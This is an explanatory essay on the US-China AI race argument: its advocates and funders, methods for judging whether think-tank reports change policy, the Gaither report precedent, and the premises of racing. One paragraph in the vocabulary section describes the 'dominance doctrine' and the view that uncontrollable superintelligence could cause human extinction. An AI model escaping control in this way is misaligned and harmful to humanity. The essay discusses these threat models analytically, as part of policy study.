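# The US-China AI race argument and whether reports change what governments and companies do

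## What the AI race argument is and who makes it

The AI race argument is the claim that the United States and China are competing to be first or dominant in artificial intelligence, and that the winner will enjoy large and lasting gains. American officials, executives, think tanks and former employees of AI laboratories have made this argument since 2017, in commission reports, essays, testimony to Congress and newspaper advertisements. They usually pair it with a request for more public money for research, fewer rules for AI companies, or a change in what American firms may sell to China.

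Governments and companies have since done much of what the reports recommended, but not necessarily because of the reports. An official who has already settled on a policy can cite a report that recommends it, and so can a company that wanted the policy all along. Whether the reports change decisions or supply reasons for decisions already made may well vary from case to case.

### The vocabulary

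People who talk about the AI race can mean different contests. One is the frontier race, to build the most capable AI first, and another is the diffusion race, to have the world use one's chips, models and standards. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the argument, quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's "AI czar", describing victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The difference matters most for chip policy. Someone who believes in the frontier race wants to keep the best chips out of China, while Sacks would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to build its own.

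An arms race, in the strict sense, is two rivals building up military capability in response to each other. Headline writers use the phrase for almost any competition in AI, and did so before 2017. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, covering 2012 to 2019, for the language of competition ("arms race", "Sputnik moment", "battle for talent"). The share of AI articles using such language peaked in 2015. Most writers used it to explain the state of the world. The Americans who most often used it to argue for a change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The study is provisional and counts rivalry between companies as well as between states, so the 2015 peak is weak evidence about China. It does suggest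 that the metaphor was available in Washington before China released its 2017 AI plan.

The frontier version of the argument uses terms from the AI laboratories. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain such an advantage the "dominance doctrine". People who hold this doctrine also believe that the builders will be able to control the system. Those who agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but do not believe it can be controlled, tend to expect human extinction instead of an American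 or Chinese victory.

Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has also had a looser official meaning. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" for the technology as a whole. In a White House statement, the word may therefore refer to AI in general rather than to machines that outthink everyone.

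Export controls are US rules that ban the export of listed goods or require a licence for it. The goods discussed here are advanced chips and the machines that make them. A think tank is a research organisation that writes mainly for policymakers. A congressional commission is a panel that Congress sets up by law to study a subject and recommend action, but it cannot enact anything itself.

### The argument since 2017

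American alarm about Chinese AI took its current form in 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That November, Eric Schmidt, who had run Google for a decade, told a security summit that China would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* begins its timeline of race rhetoric with his speech.

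In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), with Schmidt as chair. The commission published its final report in 2021.

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Senior officials then grew more concerned about AGI, according to Transformer.

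The best-known essays came next. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both men argued that the United States and its allies should reach powerful AI first. Amodei made the argument again in 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day he took office in January 2025. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival the best American ones. Later that year, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race".

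Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, with a fourth meeting due in Miami in December. The results of the Beijing and Washington meetings included an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an account in Chinese state media.

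### Who makes the argument, and who pays them

The commissions have the most formal standing. Industry insiders filled many of the NSCAI's seats, as Transformer points out, and the commission recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties with commercial suppliers. Schmidt went on to found and fund the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which has continued the NSCAI's work since 2021. The other commission, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), reports to Congress every year. Because it deals only with China, it probably benefits when Congress takes Chinese AI seriously.

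RAND is the largest of the security think tanks discussed here. It took in $469.7 million in fiscal 2025, about 71 per cent of it from federal agencies, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. The Air Force, the Army and the Pentagon's other national security clients supplied about $185 million, while private companies supplied less than $3 million. RAND also runs four federally funded centres that do research for the government and advise its leaders. It therefore has a reason to study the threats that worry its clients, whether or not those threats are real.

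CSET depends far more on one donor. Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, launched the centre in 2019 with $55 million. It later increased its support, bringing CSET's total funding to more than $100 million for the years to 2025. When CSET announced the larger grant, it listed its former staff at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress, and named the NSCAI among the bodies that had cited its research. Think tanks have to show their funders that they have influence, so they have a motive to claim a lot of it. The NSCAI citation deserves particular caution because CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, was also an NSCAI commissioner.

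Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, fund Open Philanthropy. Their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. They moved the Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna says in Forbes India's *Change agents*. Any large return would now go to philanthropy and not to them, but their charitable budget would still grow if Anthropic did well.

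Matheny later worked in the White House and then became head of RAND, where the funder continued to support his work. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, a grant page from the couple's private foundation, records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He spent some of it on a new research centre on China and a training programme in technology policy. Good Ventures also lists an earlier gift of $5.5 million and a later one of $2.5 million on similar terms. These sums are modest relative to RAND's annual revenue, but they have more effect than their size suggests because the chief executive can decide how to use them.

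A think tank's donors are not a reliable guide to its message. Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET, was wary of racing. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation's page explaining its 2019 grant, says that national security policymakers were often too focused on technological superiority. The foundation feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly would make accidents and arms-race dynamics more dangerous, and it hoped better advice would help. Yet several of the people who did the key work on the 2022 chip controls had passed through CSET, according to WIRED reporting relayed by Transformer.

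Two other think tanks that come up often, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), draw on a mix of corporate, foundation and government money. After the Chinese plan appeared, CSIS and the defence contractor Booz Allen put their names to a sponsored article in The Atlantic that likened the contest to the space race. CNAS published *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about the report, which was the source of its own warning about superiority.

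Former AI lab employees have inside knowledge, or at least a reputation for it. They may also have a stake in being right. Shortly after his essay appeared, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres, the things the essay said America must build. Transformer puts the fund at more than $1.5 billion. This could be a conflict of interest or a bet on what he believes, and one can't tell which from the investments.

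The AI companies have more varied interests. OpenAI has used competition with China to argue for faster data-centre construction, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules on training data. Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls, which would also hold back some of its competitors. Defence suppliers such as Palantir and Scale AI want the Pentagon to buy more. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, together with a handful of executives and investors, also gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

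Chip makers, above all Nvidia, accept that there is a race but draw the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's. Nvidia, which earns money from selling chips abroad, has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology.

Opponents of the race claim include academics, journalists and China specialists, and their objections differ. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, question how real the race is. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing hard, but on different dimensions from the American frontier. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, accepts that the capability gap can be measured, and asks how large a lead would ever be enough for Washington to slow down. She asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead, and none seemed to have a clear answer.

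These critics have funders as well, sometimes the same ones. Transformer's history lists Open Philanthropy's grantees among the groups that shaped Biden's policy. It also discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the magazine's primary funder and supports the Tarbell Center, the journalism organisation where the article's author was a resident. So the same donor has funded think tanks whose former staff built the chip controls and a magazine that calls the race story overstated. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported for the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn the public about AI. He also wrote about Tarbell's fellows. Funding ties are a reason to check a piece's claims, but they don't settle whether the claims are true.

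### From a report to a decision

Reports can influence decisions in several ways. The most visible is through commissions, whose recommendations members of Congress or the White House turn into law or orders. People who wrote the reports, or trained with those who did, may also later take government jobs drafting the rules. Donors have helped place such people. In 2023, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Lazzaro (2023), a Fortune article summarising a Politico investigation. Ben Buchanan, a CSET fellow who later advised Biden on AI, has responded to criticism of such arrangements by saying that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.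 Outside experts can also supply text without changing jobs. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee accused RAND of helping to draft Biden's executive order on AI. The charge was partisan, and RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Sometimes an official simply reads an essay and brings its view of the world to the next meeting. Lobbyists use the reports to support requests that their clients would have made anyway. Companies and investors can also act on the argument without waiting for any government, by building data centres or buying shares.

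## How to tell whether a report changed a decision

A report changed a decision if officials would have decided differently, or later, without it. No one can observe what the same president, facing the same Chinese companies and lobbyists, would have done without the report, so anyone who claims it changed the decision has to infer that from evidence about what did happen. Most of the evidence people offer is weaker than it looks.

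### Five grades of influence

A report can influence a government to different degrees. At the lowest level, an official has read the report, and at the next, an official has cited it. Above these, a law, rule or speech has used its wording, or the government has adopted one of its proposals. At the highest level, the government has taken a decision that it would not have taken without the report. Only this level is counterfactual influence, and the others can occur without it.

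Whether a report changed a decision is a separate question from whether it was cited or copied. A secret briefing can change a president's mind without ever being cited. A staffer whose boss has already settled on a policy can copy a think tank's paragraph into a bill because they need text quickly.

The lower grades mislead partly because reports and decisions often have a common cause. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, think-tank authors and White House staff saw the same news on the same day. If both groups then proposed tighter chip controls, the release could explain the match even if no report had influenced the White House.

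Common causes can also work over decades. *The China Backlash* (Geyiktepe and Rodrik, 2026) measured how positively or negatively several kinds of American source have written about China. Sentiment in presidential documents has fallen since the early 2000s, so the decline began well before Donald Trump's first term. Think tanks, Congress and the news media were all negative long before that, and any of them could fairly say that presidents came round to its view. The two economists interpret the pattern as opinion spreading upwards to presidents. Reports may have contributed, but their effect can't be separated from that of everything else presidents heard.

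Officials also commission and cite reports that support what they already believe. Amadori and colleagues quote a column in the news outlet Axios about background conversations with Biden's senior staff, according to which every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". If that is accurate, a citation from one of those officials is weak evidence that the report changed a decision, because the official would have wanted to beat China anyway. However, the column is one outlet's summary of unattributed talks, and the officials must have got the belief from somewhere, possibly from an earlier report. The problem is worse for commissioned studies, because an agency that pays for a study of a threat was already worried about it, and that worry may have caused both the study and the policy.

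Authors and officials are both unreliable sources on whether a report changed a decision. Authors tend to overstate their influence because they want to impress funders, while officials tend to understate it because they like to think they made up their own minds. Ben Buchanan said that he answered only to the White House, but we would expect him to say that whether or not outside groups had shaped his advice.

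### Process tracing

Political scientists who study a single event can't rerun it without the suspected cause, so they use process tracing. To test whether a report caused a decision, they list the steps that should have occurred if it did and the steps that should have occurred if something else did, then look for traces of both. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) complains that scholars often invoke the method but seldom apply it rigorously. Applying it rigorously means asking how surprising each piece of evidence would be if the report had made no difference.

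The standard tests include the hoop test and the smoking-gun test, names that the political scientist Mahoney credits to Stephen Van Evera's 1997 work. A true explanation has to pass a hoop test, so failing one rules an explanation out. A smoking-gun test is one that a false explanation would be very unlikely to pass.

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it doesn't | An example for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
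| Straw in the wind | Influence is slightly more likely | Influence is slightly less likely | An official praises the report in a speech |
| Hoop | Influence remains possible | Influence is ruled out | Officials had the argument before they settled on the policy |
| Smoking gun | Influence is strongly supported | Influence is somewhat less likely | A memo drops one option for another and gives the report as the reason |
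| Doubly decisive | Influence is confirmed and rivals fail | Influence is ruled out | Dated drafts change when the report arrives, and no other pressure had changed |

BetterEvaluation, an online guide for people who evaluate programmes, warns that evidence of the doubly decisive kind is rarely available.

Timing is the usual hoop test, but it's easy to use the wrong dates. Authors brief officials and share drafts before publication, while officials often settle on a policy months before they announce it. The dates to compare are the day the argument reached the officials and the day they decided. A report published a week before a 100-page rule almost certainly came too late to cause it, unless the officials had heard its argument earlier.

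When the same text appears in a report and a later decision, it is stronger evidence of influence the more unusual it is. "The United States must lead in AI" could have come from anywhere. A numerical threshold that appears in one report and then in a regulation is much better evidence, and a copied mistake is better still. Even then, the drafters may have only borrowed the wording for a decision they had already made.

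Testimony deserves more weight when it goes against the witness's interests. An official who admits that an outside author changed the president's mind is more believable than an author who claims to have done so.

The hardest part is ruling out other causes that would each have been enough. Suppose two think tanks recommend the same export control, and either report would have persuaded the White House. If one report had never been written, the other would still have led to the same decision. Neither report then has counterfactual influence on its own, although the two together do. Something similar may well be true of the race argument. So many people made it at once that their writing together could have mattered even if no single document did.

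### A worked example

The reasoning becomes clearer with numbers. All of the following are illustrative, and none is an estimate of any real case.

Say that before looking at the evidence, a researcher gives a probability of 0.2 that a report was necessary for a decision. The researcher then finds that the decision's text matches the report's. Such a match has a probability of 0.8 if the report was necessary, and 0.3 if it wasn't, since drafters borrow convenient language and people in Washington share phrases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the report was necessary, given the match, is

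(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4.

The match has doubled the probability that the report changed the decision, but the government would still more likely than not have done the same thing without it.

The posterior depends heavily on the 0.3 chance of a match without influence. If the text is a slogan that everyone in the field uses, that chance might be 0.6, and the posterior falls to 0.25. If the match is an unusual error that drafters would have made only 2 per cent of the time without the report, the posterior is about 0.91. (This assumes that drafters wouldn't have copied the error into a decision they had already made, though they might.) Researchers also need to avoid counting one fact twice. An official who copies a report's text will probably cite it too, so the citation adds much less evidence than it would by itself.

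The prior estimate of how often reports change decisions also matters, but people who write about think tanks rarely say where theirs comes from. Two possible sources are general theories of policymaking and experiments with real officials.

### Two theories of how ideas enter policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government, mainly about health and transport. He described three streams that flow more or less independently. In the problem stream, a crisis or a bad statistic leads officials to see a condition they had tolerated as a problem they ought to fix. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities, think tanks and congressional offices propose ideas and recombine them, often for years. The ideas that last look workable, suit the specialists' values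 and seem likely to be affordable and acceptable to the public. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from organised groups.

A "policy window" opens briefly when a new problem or a political change makes action possible. People Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then try to present a proposal they already have as a solution to the problem getting attention.

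On this theory, a report matters most if it was finished before the shock, and even an excellent report should change nothing if no window opens. Specialists have much more effect on which options officials consider than on whether officials take up the subject, so a report's influence should be easiest to see in the details of a decision. The theory also weakens the timing test, because a proposal that sat unread for four years may still cause a decision once somebody picks it up.

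Attention is also a poor guide to whether a report changed a decision. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the federal AI agenda, found that advocates of AI ethics were remarkably successful at drawing attention to social and ethical questions. But they succeeded only partly, because policymakers added those concerns to a traditional strategy built around economic and geopolitical goals.

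In his introduction to a 1992 special issue of *International Organization*, Peter Haas argued that leaders turn to "epistemic communities" when they don't understand a problem and can't tell where their interests lie. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Their influence becomes lasting when they take posts inside government. Haas based this model on his earlier work on pollution in the Mediterranean, where governments tended to support stronger controls if ecologists had gained a foothold in the administration. Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in the same issue, so the theory isn't confined to policy made in public.

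Haas's theory predicts that reports matter when the subject is new and technical, the experts agree, and some of them hold office. The influence then comes mostly from the experts, and the report is a record of their views. If the experts openly disagree, leaders can pick the ones they like, and expert advice no longer constrains them.

The two theories make different predictions about a change of government. Under Kingdon's theory, policy should change suddenly after a shock or an election and draw on proposals that were already available, while under Haas's, it should change when experts take office, with or without a shock, and gradually move away from their views when they leave. Haas's theory does not fit the race argument well, because specialists disagree about whether there is a race and what it is for. It fits better in the narrower field of chip manufacturing, where few people understand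 the supply chain.

### What happens when researchers give officials evidence

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) came closer than almost any other study to showing what governments would have done without the research. Working with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, the research team randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap measure that earlier trials had shown to raise tax payments. The other 937 got no invitation. Interviewers who didn't know which group a town was in telephoned its officials 15 to 24 months later.

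Of the invited mayors, 37.9 per cent attended. Attending raised the probability that a mayor's town used reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7 per cent in the control group. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about 20 points. The average effect across the towns of all invited mayors is roughly four points.

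These figures give a rough estimate of how often an adopted proposal was adopted because of the research. Suppose the mayors who attended would otherwise have used the letters at the control group's rate. About 42 per cent of them used the letters, and about a quarter of those did so because of the session. The other three-quarters also heard the research but would have used the letters anyway. The one-quarter share is close to the prior of 0.2 in the worked example, and it comes from conditions about as favourable as a researcher could hope for.

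The same team ran a separate experiment on beliefs with 764 officials, mostly mayors. On average, the officials gave up the equivalent of about $36 from an experimental budget to learn the results of a study on early childhood programmes, and they moved their estimates towards its findings. They gave more weight to large studies. About a quarter didn't change their estimates.

A government that adopts a measure tested in a study may not have been influenced by the study's findings. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate with people. City departments had run the trials themselves between 2015 and 2019, so the findings probably reached the people who could act on them. The cities adopted the tested measure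 in 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the evidence hardly predicted which measures they adopted. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) points out that even measures whose estimated effect was negative were adopted 25 per cent of the time.

The best predictor of whether a city followed the evidence was whether the trial had changed a letter or message the city already sent, rather than created a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so they concluded that the main obstacle was organisational inertia rather than the cost of new letters. They also asked researchers and practitioners to predict the results, and both groups overestimated how far cities would follow the evidence. People who work on reports will probably make the same mistake.

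These findings may only partly apply to security policy. A Brazilian mayor, like a president, can decide a good deal alone, but the two have little else in common. Reminder letters are cheap, easy and uncontroversial, which is partly why Hjort and colleagues chose them. Export controls cost powerful companies billions, several agencies have to agree on them, and a foreign government can retaliate. No one can run a randomised trial of a chip ban. The session also came from a trusted organisation and reputable universities, and the researchers couldn't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well.

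Secrecy could make a report more or less influential. One persuasive author can reach a closed circle of a dozen officials more easily than 1,818 town halls, but those officials also have classified intelligence, which may make an outside report redundant. The finding about inertia seems most likely to transfer. Officials should be more likely to adopt a recommendation that extends an instrument they already operate, such as a list of controlled goods, than one that requires a new institution. This is an inference from letters about parking fines and similar matters, so it would be rash to estimate the size of the effect.

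### Does talk of a race with China move people?

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes the best experiment on American policymakers. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office got one of six messages at random. The message contained a story, expert information, or only background on the think tank, and framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

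Compared with the background message, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent (proportional increases, not percentage points). Schiff and Schiff found that the competition frame did no better than the ethics frame, regardless of party. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws engaged more, which fits Haas's idea that people listen to experts when a subject is new to them.

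"Engagement" here means clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. It is at best the lowest grade of influence, since people can click without reading. No published experiment appears to have shown federal officials a message about an AI race with China and measured what they decided afterward. Claims that the race argument changes federal decisions therefore rest on case studies and testimony.

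There is more evidence about the public. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to four groups. One group read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another read that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the war warning with an appeal to common humanity from Stephen Hawking, and the control group read no article. The stay-ahead message barely changed anyone's views. The Musk version of the warning reduced support for more national investment in military AI by 27 per cent, while the Hawking version had no clear effect.

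Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only what a further argument for racing adds, and it doesn't show that race talk is ineffective. The added effect may be small because the opening sentence had already influenced respondents. Respondents also saw little conflict between racing and cooperating. Agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other, with a correlation of -0.05.

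A rival's behaviour seems to matter more than an essayist's argument. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in which 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose by a large margin, 14 points, to 53 per cent when the question supposed that another country was building them. The poll asked only about "another country", and the headline writer added China.

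Ordinary polls can show how much an opinion depends on the question, but not what caused it. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), 22 per cent said it was not too important or not at all important. But when Change Research made voters choose, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a similar ranking from a poll commissioned by a coalition of creative workers that has its own dispute with AI companies.

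In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership in it but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. RAND's analysts inferred that the worry comes from general views of China. If so, reports about AI probably didn't create the worry. Report writers could still draw on it, so it may be a common cause of both reports and decisions.

### A test case: the Gaither report and the missile gap

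The missile gap of the late 1950s is the closest precedent for the AI race argument, and most of the relevant papers are now public. In spring 1957 President Eisenhower's National Security Council asked a panel of outside experts to assess a proposal for nuclear fallout shelters. The first chairman was Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped found RAND. The panel reviewed all of American nuclear defence, which was much more than the council had intended.

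On 7 November the panel presented its findings to Eisenhower. It warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to use intercontinental missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground. It recommended dispersing and protecting the bombers, raising the planned force of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600, and building shelters across the country. The programme would have cost about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it for shelters. The defence budget at the time was roughly $40 billion a year.

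Eisenhower had read the report, or at least heard it presented, and he rejected most of it. He declined to pay for national shelters, but early in 1958 he asked Congress for well over $1 billion in extra defence money, partly for missiles, warning systems and bomber bases. His administration also raised the planned missile force to about 130. A think tank with that record today would say on its website that several of its proposals had been adopted.

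Process tracing shortens the list of measures that can be credited to the Gaither panel. The Air Force put its first bombers on ground alert on 1 October, five weeks before the panel reported, so the report can't have caused that. The rest of the bomber programme and the extra missiles came after the report but have several other possible causes. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October, and almost any president would then have asked for more missile money. A scientific panel under James Killian had warned about surprise attack in 1955, and RAND analysts had been studying the vulnerability of bomber bases for years. David Snead argues in *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War* (1999) that the Gaither panel did shape Eisenhower's later decisions. It may have brought some of them forward. The shelters are the clearest test of the panel's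 influence, since they were its most expensive proposal and had few other sponsors, and Eisenhower turned them down.

The report also became a political issue. Newspapers printed its main points in December 1957, but Eisenhower refused to release the text. Democrats, including Senators Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy, accused him of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in missiles, and Kennedy used the charge in his 1960 presidential campaign. Photographs from secret U-2 spy flights gave Eisenhower reason to doubt the charge, but he couldn't publish them.

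The United States turned out to have more intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union. In late 1957 American intelligence analysts thought the Soviet Union could have 500 within a few years. By September 1961, using satellite pictures, they put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, and even that was probably too high. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the administration still built a large missile force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The panel had been right to worry about unprotected bombers, though its forecast of Soviet missiles was badly wrong.

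Later events fit both Kingdon's and Haas's accounts. Kennedy's election opened a window, and in the Berlin crisis of 1961 he asked Congress for money for fallout shelters, though on a far smaller scale than the panel had wanted. By then, several people who had worked on the report had also joined his administration, including Paul Nitze at the Pentagon and Jerome Wiesner as science adviser. An evaluator who looked only at the first year would have missed all this, while one who looked only at the 1965 missile totals would have given the report too much credit, because the Air Force, Congress and election campaigners had all been demanding a build-up.

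### The records that would settle recent cases

The Gaither report stayed secret until 1973, and the State Department published many of the National Security Council's discussions of it only in 1990. Historians of the AI race will have to wait for similar papers. The most useful would be drafts of a decision from before and after a report arrived, agency comments on those drafts, minutes of National Security Council meetings, and officials' emails with the report's authors. A draft that contained the policy before the report arrived would refute a claim that the report influenced it.

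Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the public can request a president's records five years after he leaves office. A president can restrict some categories, including classified material and confidential advice, for up to 12 years. Records from Trump's first term became open to requests in January 2026, and Biden's will in January 2030, though advice to Biden could stay restricted until January 2037. If Trump serves out his second term, the corresponding dates are January 2034 and January 2041. Classified papers about the October 2022 chip controls could stay closed for longer, because automatic declassification normally happens after 25 years, at the end of 2047, and agencies can claim exemptions even then.

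Researchers can request Commerce Department records at any time under the Freedom of Information Act, but the department can withhold companies' trade secrets and internal deliberations less than 25 years old. Congress exempted itself from the Act. The Senate generally opens its committee records after 20 years and the House after 30, and both keep sensitive files closed for up to 50. The NSCAI is easier to study because the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued it and won rulings that it had to answer information requests and hold open meetings. Think tanks, AI companies and former employees who write essays have no duty to open their files, so their side of most exchanges with officials will become public only through lawsuits, leaks, subpoenas or the officials' own emails.

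## The case for racing, premise by premise

People who want the United States to race seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Pieced together from essays and official documents, it has five premises:

1. AI will give the country that leads in it a decisive, or at least a lasting, advantage.
2. China wants that advantage and is close to getting it.
3. Freedom and security depend on which country leads.
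4. American policy can change the order of finish.
5. Haste costs less than losing.

The conclusion that the United States should speed up its own AI, slow down China's, or both depends on all five premises in some form. Someone who accepts the first three has a reason to worry, but no reason to race if they think Washington can't affect the outcome. The premises also mean different things depending on what the prize is, and there are at least four possibilities.

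### Four versions of the race

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes an "entente" strategy for the frontier race. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. It would then use military superiority as a stick and a share in AI's benefits as a carrot to win the support of more and more countries. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Even a temporary lead could be enough if the coalition used it well.

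The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), is the fullest official statement of the diffusion race. Sacks signed the introduction with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. They wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", as quoted in The Hill. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends exporting the whole American "stack" of hardware, models, software, applications and standards to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. It warns that these countries will turn to rivals if the United States doesn't meet their demand. It also supports open-weight models because they could become standards in business and research worldwide.

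These two versions imply opposite policies on selling chips to China. On the frontier view, every advanced chip sold there shortens the American lead. On the diffusion view, every chip that Nvidia can't sell there leaves a customer for Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, and developers who learn to build for Huawei's chips may later export models that run on them. Both effects are real, and which matters more probably depends on when very powerful AI arrives. If it is two years away, China has little time to build up its chip industry, so the chips it can buy now matter most. If it is twenty years away, keeping China dependent on American suppliers might matter much more.

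Sacks applied the diffusion argument to China itself, but the Action Plan doesn't go that far. It recommends denying computing power to "foreign adversaries", exploring ways to verify where exported chips are, and extending controls to the components of chipmaking machines. Allies that undercut American controls could face tariffs. The plan therefore combines diffusion among allies with denial to China, so both sides of the argument about chip sales can find support in it.

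The race to equip armed forces is a contest to put better weapons, intelligence and logistics into service. The Action Plan says the United States must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to keep its military pre-eminence. It recommends automating military workflows, comparing AI adoption with that of rival forces, and arranging priority access to commercial computing in an emergency. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that the decisive advantage may go to whichever country fields AI fastest, even if its models aren't the best. Certifying vendors and models can take the United States more than a year, so on this view the Pentagon would gain more from faster procurement than from a smarter model.

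In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, objected to calling this contest an arms race. In an arms race, rivals raise military spending unusually fast, and he found that military AI was too small a part of defence budgets to qualify. AI is also a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. But Scharre thought that militaries afraid of falling behind might deploy systems before testing them properly. His point about spending describes the years before ChatGPT and may be out of date, but the danger of inadequate testing doesn't depend on the size of the budgets.

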